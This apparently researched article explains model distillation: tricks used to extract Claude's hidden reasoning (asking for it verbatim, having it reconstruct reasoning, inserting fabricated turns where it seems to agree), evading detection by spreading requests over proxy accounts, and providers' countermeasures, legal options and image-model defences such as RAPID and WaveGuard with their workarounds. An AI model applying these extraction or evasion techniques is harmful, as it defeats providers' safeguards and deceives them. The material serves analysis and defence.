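When a provider hides a model's reasoning trace, distillers try to make the model reveal it. The simplest method is to ask the model to repeat its reasoning character by character. One laboratory tested 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. DeepSeek obtained reasoning without needing the original trace. It showed Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led there. This reconstruction may differ from what the model originally wrote, but a student model can learn from it as long as the steps are sound.

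Distillers can also try to extract a model's reasoning from saved conversations. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's program sends back the whole conversation each time. On some Claude models this includes the earlier reasoning in encrypted form, which Claude can read but the customer can't. A distiller can save the encrypted blocks, send them from another account and try to get Claude to reveal their contents. On newer models, Anthropic's support site explains, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it. If any other account sends the block, the service drops the block and processes the request without an error message. A distiller's saved transcripts therefore become much less useful when Anthropic bans the account that produced them.

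Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation with Claude. A customer who can edit that context can insert a turn in which Claude appears to have agreed to print its reasoning, then ask Claude to continue. Honest developers also edit conversations, for instance to shorten them, and some had to change their software after Anthropic introduced its new measures.

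### About 670 exchanges per account

In the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February, 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, or about 670 each. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven exchanges a day per account, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. A lifetime limit of 300 exchanges per account would have forced the distillers to open about 53,000 accounts, and would have locked out ordinary customers within days.

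Usage per account varied widely around this average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so each must have averaged more than 3,400. Traffic from Alibaba's operators peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all those accounts were active on the busiest day, each sent an average of about 860 requests, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A provider can notice that without linking any accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the joint advisory's warning signs include round-the-clock use without idle periods and new subscriptions that immediately run at their maximum. Limits on single accounts therefore catch distillers who use each account heavily, but distillers can stay under those limits by spreading their requests over more accounts.

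Proxy networks supply the accounts. The agencies describe a grey market of such resellers, known as "transfer stations", which spread requests over American providers' own APIs, cloud companies and other intermediaries. If one route fails, the software switches to the next. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and in October it described networks that control hundreds of thousands, using false identities and stolen payment methods.

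Most of these networks' customers may have no interest in copying a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used resellers to run fake dating profiles, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application about pox viruses. So even when a provider establishes that one operator runs a thousand accounts, it doesn't know whether any of the people behind them is distilling. Bans don't last long either. After Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that served virologists, the operator was back within days.

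The networks also mix distillation with other customers' requests, which makes distillation hard to detect in any single account. Suppose a weak sign of distillation, such as a demand for complete reasoning in a fixed format, appears in 10 percent of honest requests and 20 percent of a distiller's. The provider can learn almost nothing from one request, but much more from 1,000, because honest traffic would contain about 100 requests with the sign, give or take 10, and a distiller's would contain about 200. If only a tenth of the 1,000 requests come from a distiller, however, the expected number falls to 110, which could easily be chance.

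The provider can recover the difference by linking accounts. If shared payment methods or matching timing tie together 150 accounts with 670 requests each, the window holds about 100,000 requests. Honest traffic would contain 10,050 requests with the sign, with a standard deviation of 95. The mixed traffic would contain about 11,055, which is more than ten standard deviations higher. In practice, a provider would need a wider margin than this calculation suggests, because honest customers differ from one another. The window also has to cover the right period, because a two-day campaign may not show up in a monthly average.

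Linking accounts only helps to detect collections above a certain size, though. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). At 670 exchanges each, eight accounts could collect 5,000 answers. No traffic detector is likely to flag so little activity, and a developer can reuse the answers to train any number of student models.

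### Making copying expensive or useless

Identity checks are meant to make accounts harder to get. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. The tighter checks also burden the students, researchers and small firms these programmes are meant to serve. They work less well against networks that use other people's identities, as the thefts of Azure keys had already shown.

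Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks. Someone testing 12,000 ways to get past the filter could previously learn for free which ones it stops, but can now be charged for blocked attempts. The charge applies only in areas where Anthropic says the false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. Persistent offenders also face tighter usage limits, and the company says it has banned some accounts in less than two hours.

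A provider can also give a suspected distiller answers that are less useful for training. The agencies recommend limiting the depth of the reasoning, varying how the model reaches a correct answer, or making the style inconsistent. They also suggest moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller who is openly refused can open another account, but one who doesn't notice the change may spend weeks collecting poor data. However, the agencies report that the distilling companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable 5, noticed that the safeguards were degrading its attacks, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another provider.

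Secret changes are also the harshest measure for a wrongly suspected customer. A blocked customer can complain, but a developer who unknowingly gets a weaker model may ship bad code, and a researcher may publish false measurements of a model she wasn't using. Under the agencies' approach, only confirmed distillers get answers altered with less regard for quality, but the provider itself decides who is confirmed, and the customer can't contest that decision.

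Antidistillation sampling tries to spoil the training data while keeping the answers good. Wallace and colleagues had done this for whole translations in 2020, and the newer methods do it one token at a time. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each candidate token it estimates h, the harm that training on this token would do to the stand-in, and adds a multiple of it to the token's logit z:

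adjusted logit = z + λh

The number λ determines how much quality the provider will give up. Suppose two wordings have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, and only the second would harm a student, with h = 1. With λ = 0.5 the logits become 2.0 and 2.3, and the second wording's probability rises from 45 to 57 percent. Where only one token makes sense, say with logits of 8 and 1, the adjustment changes almost nothing. The method therefore works at the many points where several continuations are acceptable. A larger λ gives better protection but worse answers for every user. The real student may also differ from the stand-in, and a distiller can have another model rewrite the traces before training on them.

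### What Anthropic says its defences achieved

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 percent fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The main new measure was a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic considers it roughly as robust as the classifiers that keep Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and reports a false positive rate below 0.1 percent.

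These are Anthropic's own measurements, and outsiders can't repeat them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers have found a method that it misses, the figures would show a decline. The count also covers only reasoning tokens on Anthropic's own platform. It would fall if a rival switched to collecting grades, tasks or final answers, or moved to a cloud company that resells Claude. Zhipu's switch to other models suggests that some of the copying moved elsewhere. Anthropic expects that it and the distillers will keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and it concedes that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

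A false positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean a million wrongly blocked requests for every billion legitimate ones. A business that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could expect ten of them to fail, and under the new rule it may have to pay for them. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how common distillation is. If distillers send one request in a thousand and the classifier catches every one, about half of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A rate below 0.1 percent is still good for a filter of this kind, and most customers will never notice it. But the errors probably won't be spread evenly, because people who study how models reason, or who test thousands of similar prompts, send requests that look most like a distiller's.

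Anthropic says its defences have also cost it significant revenue, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A provider with less income to spare might hesitate to do the same, and distillers can move to whichever provider has the weakest controls.

### How much of the rivals' ability comes from distillation

The advisory treats distillation as the main source of progress in Chinese AI. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and said distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

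The volume of copied text doesn't show how much distillation contributed. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 300 million tokens, or 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3. Yet the last stages of training need comparatively little data and strongly affect what a model can do, as DeepSeek's own 800,000 examples show. Anthropic's count also leaves out anything DeepSeek took from other providers or without being detected. Measuring the contribution of distillation would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

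The available evidence comes from interested parties. Anthropic sells a competing product and has consistently supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argues that rapid Chinese progress makes the restrictions look ineffective, but that much of this progress comes from American models. If that is true, the progress doesn't undermine the case for the restrictions. Anthropic's attributions may still be right, and it says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But logs can at best be used to identify who sent which requests, not to measure how much a model improved as a result.

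Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained models on the answers of American models. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers published a method that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but does not tell companies to distil American models. In talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

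American companies have done similar things. Under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The providers also trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. That history weakens the providers' moral complaint about distillation more than their practical one. A distiller that opens accounts under false names deceives the provider, which a company reading public web pages does not do, but the pirated books show that American developers have also acted wrongly.

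Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT in 2023 did learn its refusals, but they were trained on a broad sample of its answers. A company that collects only coding or cybersecurity answers gets the skill without the refusals. Anthropic says this happened with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. An American government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable model for cyberattacks among those with public weights, and Anthropic's own researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass. That is worrying, although anyone who has a model's weights can usually train its safeguards away, whether or not its developer distilled it from another model.

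### What the law can do

The providers' clearest complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's February accusation rests on its terms of service and regional restrictions. A provider can close an account for a breach without going to court. Winning damages is much harder, because the provider must identify the company behind the account, show its financial losses and enforce a judgment abroad. A laboratory that buys a ready-made collection of answers from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms.

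Trade-secret law probably gives providers little protection against distillation, even though they keep their weights and methods secret. American law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and a provider sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes that distillation as the providers describe it is "very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim". One recent lawsuit claimed that getting around a model's safeguards was a theft of trade secrets, but the parties settled before a court decided the point. Trade-secret law may be more likely to protect hidden reasoning than ordinary answers, because the provider takes steps to conceal it and the distiller has to use a trick to get it.

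Copyright protects providers even less. American copyright requires a human author, which a model's answer usually lacks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer. Copyright also covers only a particular expression, not the skill behind it. If a provider sued, the rival could argue, as American developers do about books, that training a model on a text is fair use.

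LawAI considers how distillers get access a more serious legal question. It warns against treating every breach of a provider's terms as theft, because the word would then have no limit. But using false identities or other ways around access controls could support a civil or criminal claim under American computer-fraud law, so on this view the 24,000 accounts matter more in court than the 16 million answers.

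The American government has remedies that don't depend on a provider winning a lawsuit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that where covert distillation amounts to theft, the government could impose sanctions or add companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. On 16 November the government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Chinese developers have asked their country's industry regulator what separates ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data, according to a person familiar with the discussions.

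## 2023 to 2026: outputs of image services train rival models

Academic groups have distilled image models openly, whereas the companies accused of distilling American language models tried to hide it. The academic groups often name the teacher model in a paper's title and post its images for anyone to download. The method is the same as for text, except that the student model learns from prompts and images.

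### Midjourney's complaint

JourneyDB, a data set from 2023, contains about 4 million pictures. Most came from Midjourney, whose customers generated them in public channels on the chat platform Discord, so the collectors could copy both prompts and pictures without sending Midjourney any requests. HQ-Edit, a data set from 2024, contains 197,000 examples of edited pictures, which its makers produced with OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images.

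The best-known dispute about mass collection began in March 2024, when Midjourney blamed a day-long outage on automated requests from paid accounts. It said Stability AI employees had used the accounts to collect prompts and pictures in bulk, and it banned all of the company's employees. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, replied that he had not ordered this and was investigating. He said his team had not been scraping Midjourney and was using synthetic and other data instead, and that if an employee had caused the outage, it was unintentional. Neither company published evidence that settled the matter.

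Stability had developed the first Stable Diffusion without querying anyone's service, so the accusation, if true, would mean the company had changed its method. Midjourney seems to have noticed the collection because it overloaded the service. The same requests spread over a few months might have gone unnoticed.

### Learning from GPT-4o

GPT-4o's image generator was far better than open models at following complicated prompts. Within months of its release in March 2025, several groups had published training sets made with it.

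In *ShareGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 45,000 pictures generated from text and 46,000 edits of existing pictures. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the prompts. The researchers used these 91,000 examples to train all the weights of Janus-Pro-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights that builds a picture token by token. Training went through the examples three times and took six hours on eight processors.

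GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The training raised the student's GenEval score from 0.76 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Other groups report 0.84 for GPT-4o, so the training closed about half the gap. The student also learned to edit pictures, which it could not do before, and scored 3.26 out of 5 on an editing test where others measured GPT-4o at 4.20.

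The GenEval gain is uncertain because it depends on the group's own test of Janus-Pro, which gave a score of 0.76. Other papers list the same model at 0.80, which would leave no gain. In a blind comparison on 52 prompts, the trained model won 27, tied 14 and lost 11, but one person did all the judging.

A university group could afford these data even at the highest quality. When OpenAI offered the generator through its API in April 2025, it estimated that a square picture would cost about 2 cents at low quality, 7 cents at medium and 19 cents at high. At those prices, 91,000 pictures would cost about $1,800, $6,400 or $17,300, plus a charge for uploading the pictures to be edited. Alpaca's makers, by comparison, had paid OpenAI less than $500 for their text.

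Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-4o*, chose their 179,000 examples more selectively. They asked GPT-4o for things that photographs rarely show:

- 38,000 impossible objects and scenes, such as a cube-shaped football
- 73,000 pictures that combine people, objects or places from two to four reference pictures
- 68,000 arrangements with exact numbers, colours and positions, such as a belt, a plate and three table tennis paddles

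The student model was Bagel, an open model that both reads and generates images. Training lasted 24,000 steps and updated every part of Bagel except the network that compresses and decompresses images. Bagel's GenEval score rose from 0.82 to 0.89, higher than its teacher's.

The student probably isn't better than GPT-4o at following prompts. GenEval's detector makes mistakes. For example, it tends to reject a correctly drawn green hot dog because the color is unusual. Good models also now score so close together that the test hardly separates them. The group therefore wrote a harder version, GenEval++, with 280 prompts and a language model as the judge. On this test, the student's score rose from 0.37 to 0.68, while GPT-4o scored 0.74.

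A student model can still avoid learning some of its teacher's errors. When GPT-4o drew three watches instead of four, the researchers kept the picture and changed the caption to "three". Their rule was "There are no invalid images, only invalid text." People distilling mathematical reasoning have no such easy fix, because changing the question rarely makes a wrong proof right.

The largest of these sets is for image editing. In *GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M A Million-Scale, GPT-Generated Image Dataset* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues took three existing collections of edits, including HQ-Edit, and used OpenAI's API to regenerate the edited pictures in high quality. At the list price of 19 cents each, 1.5 million pictures would cost $285,000. They also used GPT-4o to rewrite instructions that no longer matched the new pictures, but could afford this for only about a tenth of one collection.

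They fine-tuned FLUX.1 Kontext, an editing model with public weights, and tested it on GEdit-EN, where a language model scores edits out of 10. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 6.26 to 7.12, while GPT-4o scored 7.49. Their best version reached 7.24, but it also had an extra network for reading prompts, so 7.12 better reflects the effect of the data.

In *OpenGPT-4o-Image*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) produced a smaller set of 80,000 examples, sorted into 51 kinds of task. They trained several student models on it, and UniWorld-V1 improved the most on ImgEdit, an editing test scored out of 5. The table compares one or two results from each set.

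| Training set | Student | Test | Before | After | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT-4o-Image | Janus-Pro-7B | GenEval | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Echo-4o-Image | Bagel | GenEval++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Echo-4o-Image | Bagel | OmniContext (combining reference pictures, out of 10) | 5.55 | 8.09 | 8.75 |
| GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M | FLUX.1 Kontext | GEdit-EN | 6.26 | 7.12 | 7.49 |
| OpenGPT-4o-Image | UniWorld-V1 | ImgEdit | 3.26 | 3.86 | 4.20 |

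Researchers have also used Google's models to produce training data. In October 2025 Apple researchers released Pico-Banana-400K, a dataset of about 400,000 edits that Google's Nano Banana made to real photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the edits.

By 2026 this way of making data was well established. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts the distillation of synthetic data among the main drivers of recent progress and describes a shift from scraping the web to generating training data. Developers can also generate such data with open models or their own, so the survey's account doesn't show how much of it comes from rivals' services.

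### What a picture teaches

Ye and colleagues ask why anyone would train an image model on another model's pictures, and answer that the value lies in how well a picture matches its prompt. The benefit isn't obvious, because there are billions of real photographs, and they still have better light and texture than any generated picture. In mathematics, by contrast, a strong language model can write better solutions to a problem than most of those on the web.

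A photograph captioned "a violin" may also show a chair, a window and part of a person. GPT-4o, when asked for a violin and two pairs of chopsticks, tends to draw only those objects against a plain background, so a model trained on such images can learn which word belongs to which shape. Someone training a model on GPT-4o's outputs can also request rare combinations, such as eight red apples, whereas someone collecting photographs has to find them.

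An experiment with a single student model supports this explanation. Ye and colleagues trained Bagel separately on their own set and on ShareGPT-4o-Image, with the same settings. Bagel's GenEval score rose from 0.820 to 0.895 with their set, but only to 0.838 with ShareGPT-4o-Image. Many of the prompts in ShareGPT-4o-Image came from ordinary photographs, so GPT-4o had mostly redrawn things that existing data already covered. Those pictures still improved the look of Bagel's output. This resembles Gudibande and colleagues' finding with text that broad imitation transferred ChatGPT's style, while narrow imitation transferred a skill. However, Ye and colleagues were testing their own set, and GenEval tests the kind of prompt they had collected.

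*GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M* offers better evidence that the teacher matters. It took 100,000 examples from HQ-Edit, kept the original pictures and instructions, and replaced the edited results with new ones from OpenAI's 2025 model. An open model scored 4.34 on GEdit-EN when trained on the old results and 5.67 when trained on the new ones. Only the edited results differed, so the improvement must have come from the newer teacher's pictures.

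Generated images lack some of the information that helps in distilling a language model. They come without log-probabilities, so a distiller can't tell from one image how likely the alternatives were. Requesting several images for the same prompt shows how much they vary, but the distiller has to pay for each. Images also come without a reasoning trace, so if a service plans an image before drawing it, the customer doesn't receive the plan.

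Seeing only the final output is less of a handicap when training on images than on text, where the answer to a calculation doesn't show how to calculate it. Much of the solution is visible in a picture; one of eight apples, for example, shows a way to arrange them. Each picture also provides many training targets. Janus-Pro represents a picture as 576 tokens, all of which a student model can learn to predict without anyone having to trick the service into revealing them. But many of those tokens concern details such as the grain of a table or the shade of a wall, and teach the student little about following prompts.

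The missing steps may matter more for pictures that depend on knowledge or calculation, such as a diagram of forces on a bridge. OpenGPT-4o-Image includes 10,000 scientific illustrations but uses benchmarks that don't test scientific accuracy, so the scores can't show whether the student models learned any science or only what a textbook figure looks like.

Models trained on the outputs of image services also get no examples of refusals, unlike the models that imitated ChatGPT. The pictures collected from an image service come only from requests that passed its filters, so a model trained on them can't learn which requests to refuse.

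### Gains outside the covered tasks

Most of the improvement came in tasks that the training sets were designed to cover. Bagel improved by more than 80 percent on GenEval++, which its trainers had written to test the same skills. On DPG-Bench, an older test with long, detailed prompts, it improved only from 85.1 to 86.1 out of 100. But even on GenEval++, it got 24 of the 40 simplest counting prompts right before training and 23 after.

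The editing results are similarly uneven. After training on 1.5 million edits, FLUX.1 Kontext improved at changing materials and portraits. Its score for editing text in images rose only from 6.10 to 6.22, while GPT-4o scored 8.45. The best version's score for drawing a given person or object in a new picture fell slightly, from 8.20 to 7.99, on a test where GPT-4o scored 8.95.

A student model can also learn its teacher's flaws. When the researchers trained a model only on edits that combined several instructions, it began to alter parts of the picture that it should have left unchanged. These examples did help when mixed with simpler edits.

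OpenAI's models scored the results in several of these tests, and Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write the checklists for one of them. A judge from the teacher's model family may give higher scores to pictures that resemble the teacher's, which would exaggerate the gains. But the same data improved students with quite different designs, so this bias seems unlikely to explain all of the gains.

A rival can't copy a whole image service with 100,000 pictures, but it can buy a particular skill for a few thousand dollars. This is hard to stop with quotas, because 91,000 pictures would be about 0.002 percent of one week's output on a service that makes 4 billion a week. OpenGPT-4o-Image found that going from 30,000 to 40,000 examples added little. Linking accounts, as Anthropic does, works best against collections much larger than this.

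### RAPID: a decoder that spoils the lesson

Since a provider can't easily recognise such a small collection, some researchers have tried to make every picture less useful for training. Artists already had such tools. Glaze, for example, alters a painting slightly so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. These tools search for a separate alteration for each picture, which took about two minutes per picture in tests on one graphics card. That is too slow for a service that has to answer in seconds.

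In *RAPID* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), as in Stable Diffusion, the model first generates a compressed picture z, and a decoder D₀ expands it to full size. *RAPID* retrains the decoder once, before the service opens, so that all its pictures carry a disruptive alteration. The new decoder D takes no longer to run than the old one.

A student that uses latent diffusion starts its training by compressing the pictures it has collected. RAPID therefore needs two pictures that look the same to a person but differ after compression. Call the ordinary picture x = D₀(z) and the altered one x′ = D(z), and let E and R be the encoder and decoder of a stand-in for the unknown student. The training minimises

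a · (visible difference between x and x′) − b · (distance between E(x) and E(x′)) − c · (colour difference between x and R(E(x′)))

The first term keeps the alteration hard to see and has by far the largest weight. It combines four measures, because in early trials a decoder could score well on any single one and still produce obvious stains or colour shifts. The second term pushes the compressed versions apart. The third makes the student's decoder produce wrong colours when it expands the picture again. Without it, training produced alterations that changed the compressed version a lot but had little effect on the expanded picture.

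Glaze and similar tools are designed to move each picture towards a chosen target, which works badly when all pictures share one decoder. Suppose changing a decoder setting by s moves the compressed version of one picture by 2s and that of another by −s. If the aim is to move both by +1, the best compromise is s = 0.2, which moves them by 0.4 and −0.2. RAPID allows movement in any direction, so if the limit on visible change permits s = 1, the pictures move by 2 and −1.

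The researchers tested RAPID on four open image models and four subjects: animal faces, human faces, landscapes and Pokémon. For each combination, they generated 500 pictures, used them to fine-tune an open model called SSD, and scored the quality of SSD's own pictures from 1 to 5. With animal faces generated by PixArt, SSD scored 3.10 after training on ordinary pictures and 1.59 after training on altered ones. Results were similar for the other subjects, and the models trained on altered pictures produced images with stripes and false colours.

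These numbers are less impressive when compared with the student's scores before any training. SSD started at 4.63 on animal faces, so training on unprotected pictures had already made it much worse. Such training lowered the student's score in 15 of the 16 combinations of teacher and subject, though sometimes only slightly. On landscapes with PixArt as the teacher, for example, the score fell from 4.51 to 4.32. A real distiller would not use a training method that made the student worse. The experiment shows that altered pictures do more damage than ordinary ones, but it does not show that they would have stopped Bagel from learning to count paddles.

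A distiller can also undo part of the damage. Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files raised the student's score from 1.59 to 2.59, which recovers about two thirds of the loss. Adding random noise instead raised it to 2.74. More elaborate countermeasures, such as running the pictures through another model's encoder and decoder, helped less. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for combining these methods.

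RAPID works only against students that compress images roughly as the stand-in does. It caused smaller losses when the student was PixArt or SDXL instead of SSD, and nobody has tested it on a student like Janus-Pro, which divides an image into tokens. The teacher also needs a suitable decoder. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4o's generator to show whether RAPID could work with it.

RAPID also alters the pictures that honest customers receive. The examples in the paper look almost identical to the originals, but the changes can become visible when a customer edits them. An editor based on Stable Diffusion, for example, compresses and expands a picture just as a student model would. In a preliminary experiment on portraits, this step gave RAPID's pictures an average colour error of 7.17, compared with 0.06 for ordinary ones. People can usually notice a difference of 1 or 2, so a designer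 using such an editor would see the colours shift without knowing why.

### WaveGuard: hiding a style

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes WaveGuard, which leaves the image model unchanged and adds a small network after it. The network alters each picture before the customer receives it, changing no colour value by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

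The network learns to alter pictures so that they all resemble the same black-and-white image once Stable Diffusion's encoder has compressed them. A student model trained on the altered pictures therefore learns a muddled version of the style. To keep the alteration hard to see, the network processes coarse shapes and fine edges differently. Its training includes simulated JPEG compression and blurring so that the effect persists when someone saves a smaller file.

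WaveGuard takes about 0.025 seconds to process a 512-by-512-pixel picture. Mist, an older tool that runs a separate search for each picture, takes 20 seconds. At 4 billion pictures a week, a provider would need about 165 graphics cards for WaveGuard and 135,000 for Mist.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion for each of 28 artists, including Monet and Munch, and used the copies as teachers. They trained student models on the teachers' pictures and measured how similar the styles were. Without protection, the similarity was 0.83. WaveGuard lowered it to 0.64 and Mist to 0.46, but Mist changed the pictures more visibly. Gao and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some protection for better pictures and speed.

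Again, a distiller has easy ways around the protection. In a separate test, WaveGuard lowered the similarity from 0.86 to 0.61. JPEG compression raised it back to 0.76. DiffPure, a published method that adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it, raised it to 0.83, undoing most of the protection. Mixing in clean pictures from elsewhere also helped the student, but in a set of ten, five had to be clean before the protection began to weaken, and eight before most of it was gone.

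This test suits cases where someone copies one artist's style from a handful of pictures. It is much less useful to a provider whose rival wants a model that follows instructions better. Neither WaveGuard's tests nor RAPID's measured counting, placement or editing, the skills that the student models of 2025 gained from GPT-4o. A student model might still learn to count and place objects from images with the wrong tint.

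Timing also favors the distiller, because a provider can't change its alteration to a picture after delivering it. Someone who stores the pictures can wait for a better way to remove the alterations and then train again.

### Watermarks in students

A provider can try to prove afterwards that a rival trained on its outputs, instead of trying to spoil the training. Text watermarks are fairly well suited to this. In a common scheme, the service uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

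A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference. If it had not been trained on such text, about 5,000 of every 10,000 tokens it writes would come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations too high, which would hardly ever happen by chance. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found such traces in students with high confidence, even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark.

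Image watermarks usually hide a faint pattern in the pixels, and they transfer much less well. Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) found in *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* that the existing watermarks they tested did not survive in diffusion students. Some disappeared when the student compressed the images, and others during training, as the student learned to remove noise added to the compressed images. Wang and colleagues consider it uncertain whether traces remain detectable after distillation.

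The watermark fails for the same reason that JPEG compression weakens RAPID. The watermark and RAPID both hide a small signal in a picture, and a student model can learn what the picture shows without preserving that signal. A text watermark, by contrast, is in the choice of words, which the student is trained to predict.

Image models that work token by token are closer to language models in this respect. Meintz and colleagues designed a watermark for them that favours certain image tokens, and reported that models of the same type inherit it when trained on the watermarked images. However, a provider can't control which type of model a rival trains.

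### Terms that nobody seems to enforce

Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI all forbid customers to use their services or outputs to train competing models or develop competing services. In the one well-known case of a provider acting against a rival for collecting its pictures, Midjourney banned Stability AI's staff after an outage. OpenAI does not seem to have taken public action against any of the groups that trained models on GPT-4o's pictures.

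OpenAI may regard academic work as harmless, or even as useful publicity, but some of these researchers work for its competitors. One researcher on GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M works at Adobe, which sells its own image generator, and several on OpenGPT-4o-Image belong to the team that makes Kling, a commercial video and image generator. These affiliations don't show that either company trained a product on the data. Both datasets are public, so any company can download them without opening an OpenAI account or accepting OpenAI's terms.

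GPT-IMAGE-EDIT-1.5M also acknowledges computing support from a Microsoft research programme, although Microsoft had helped OpenAI ban users suspected of distilling its models earlier that year.
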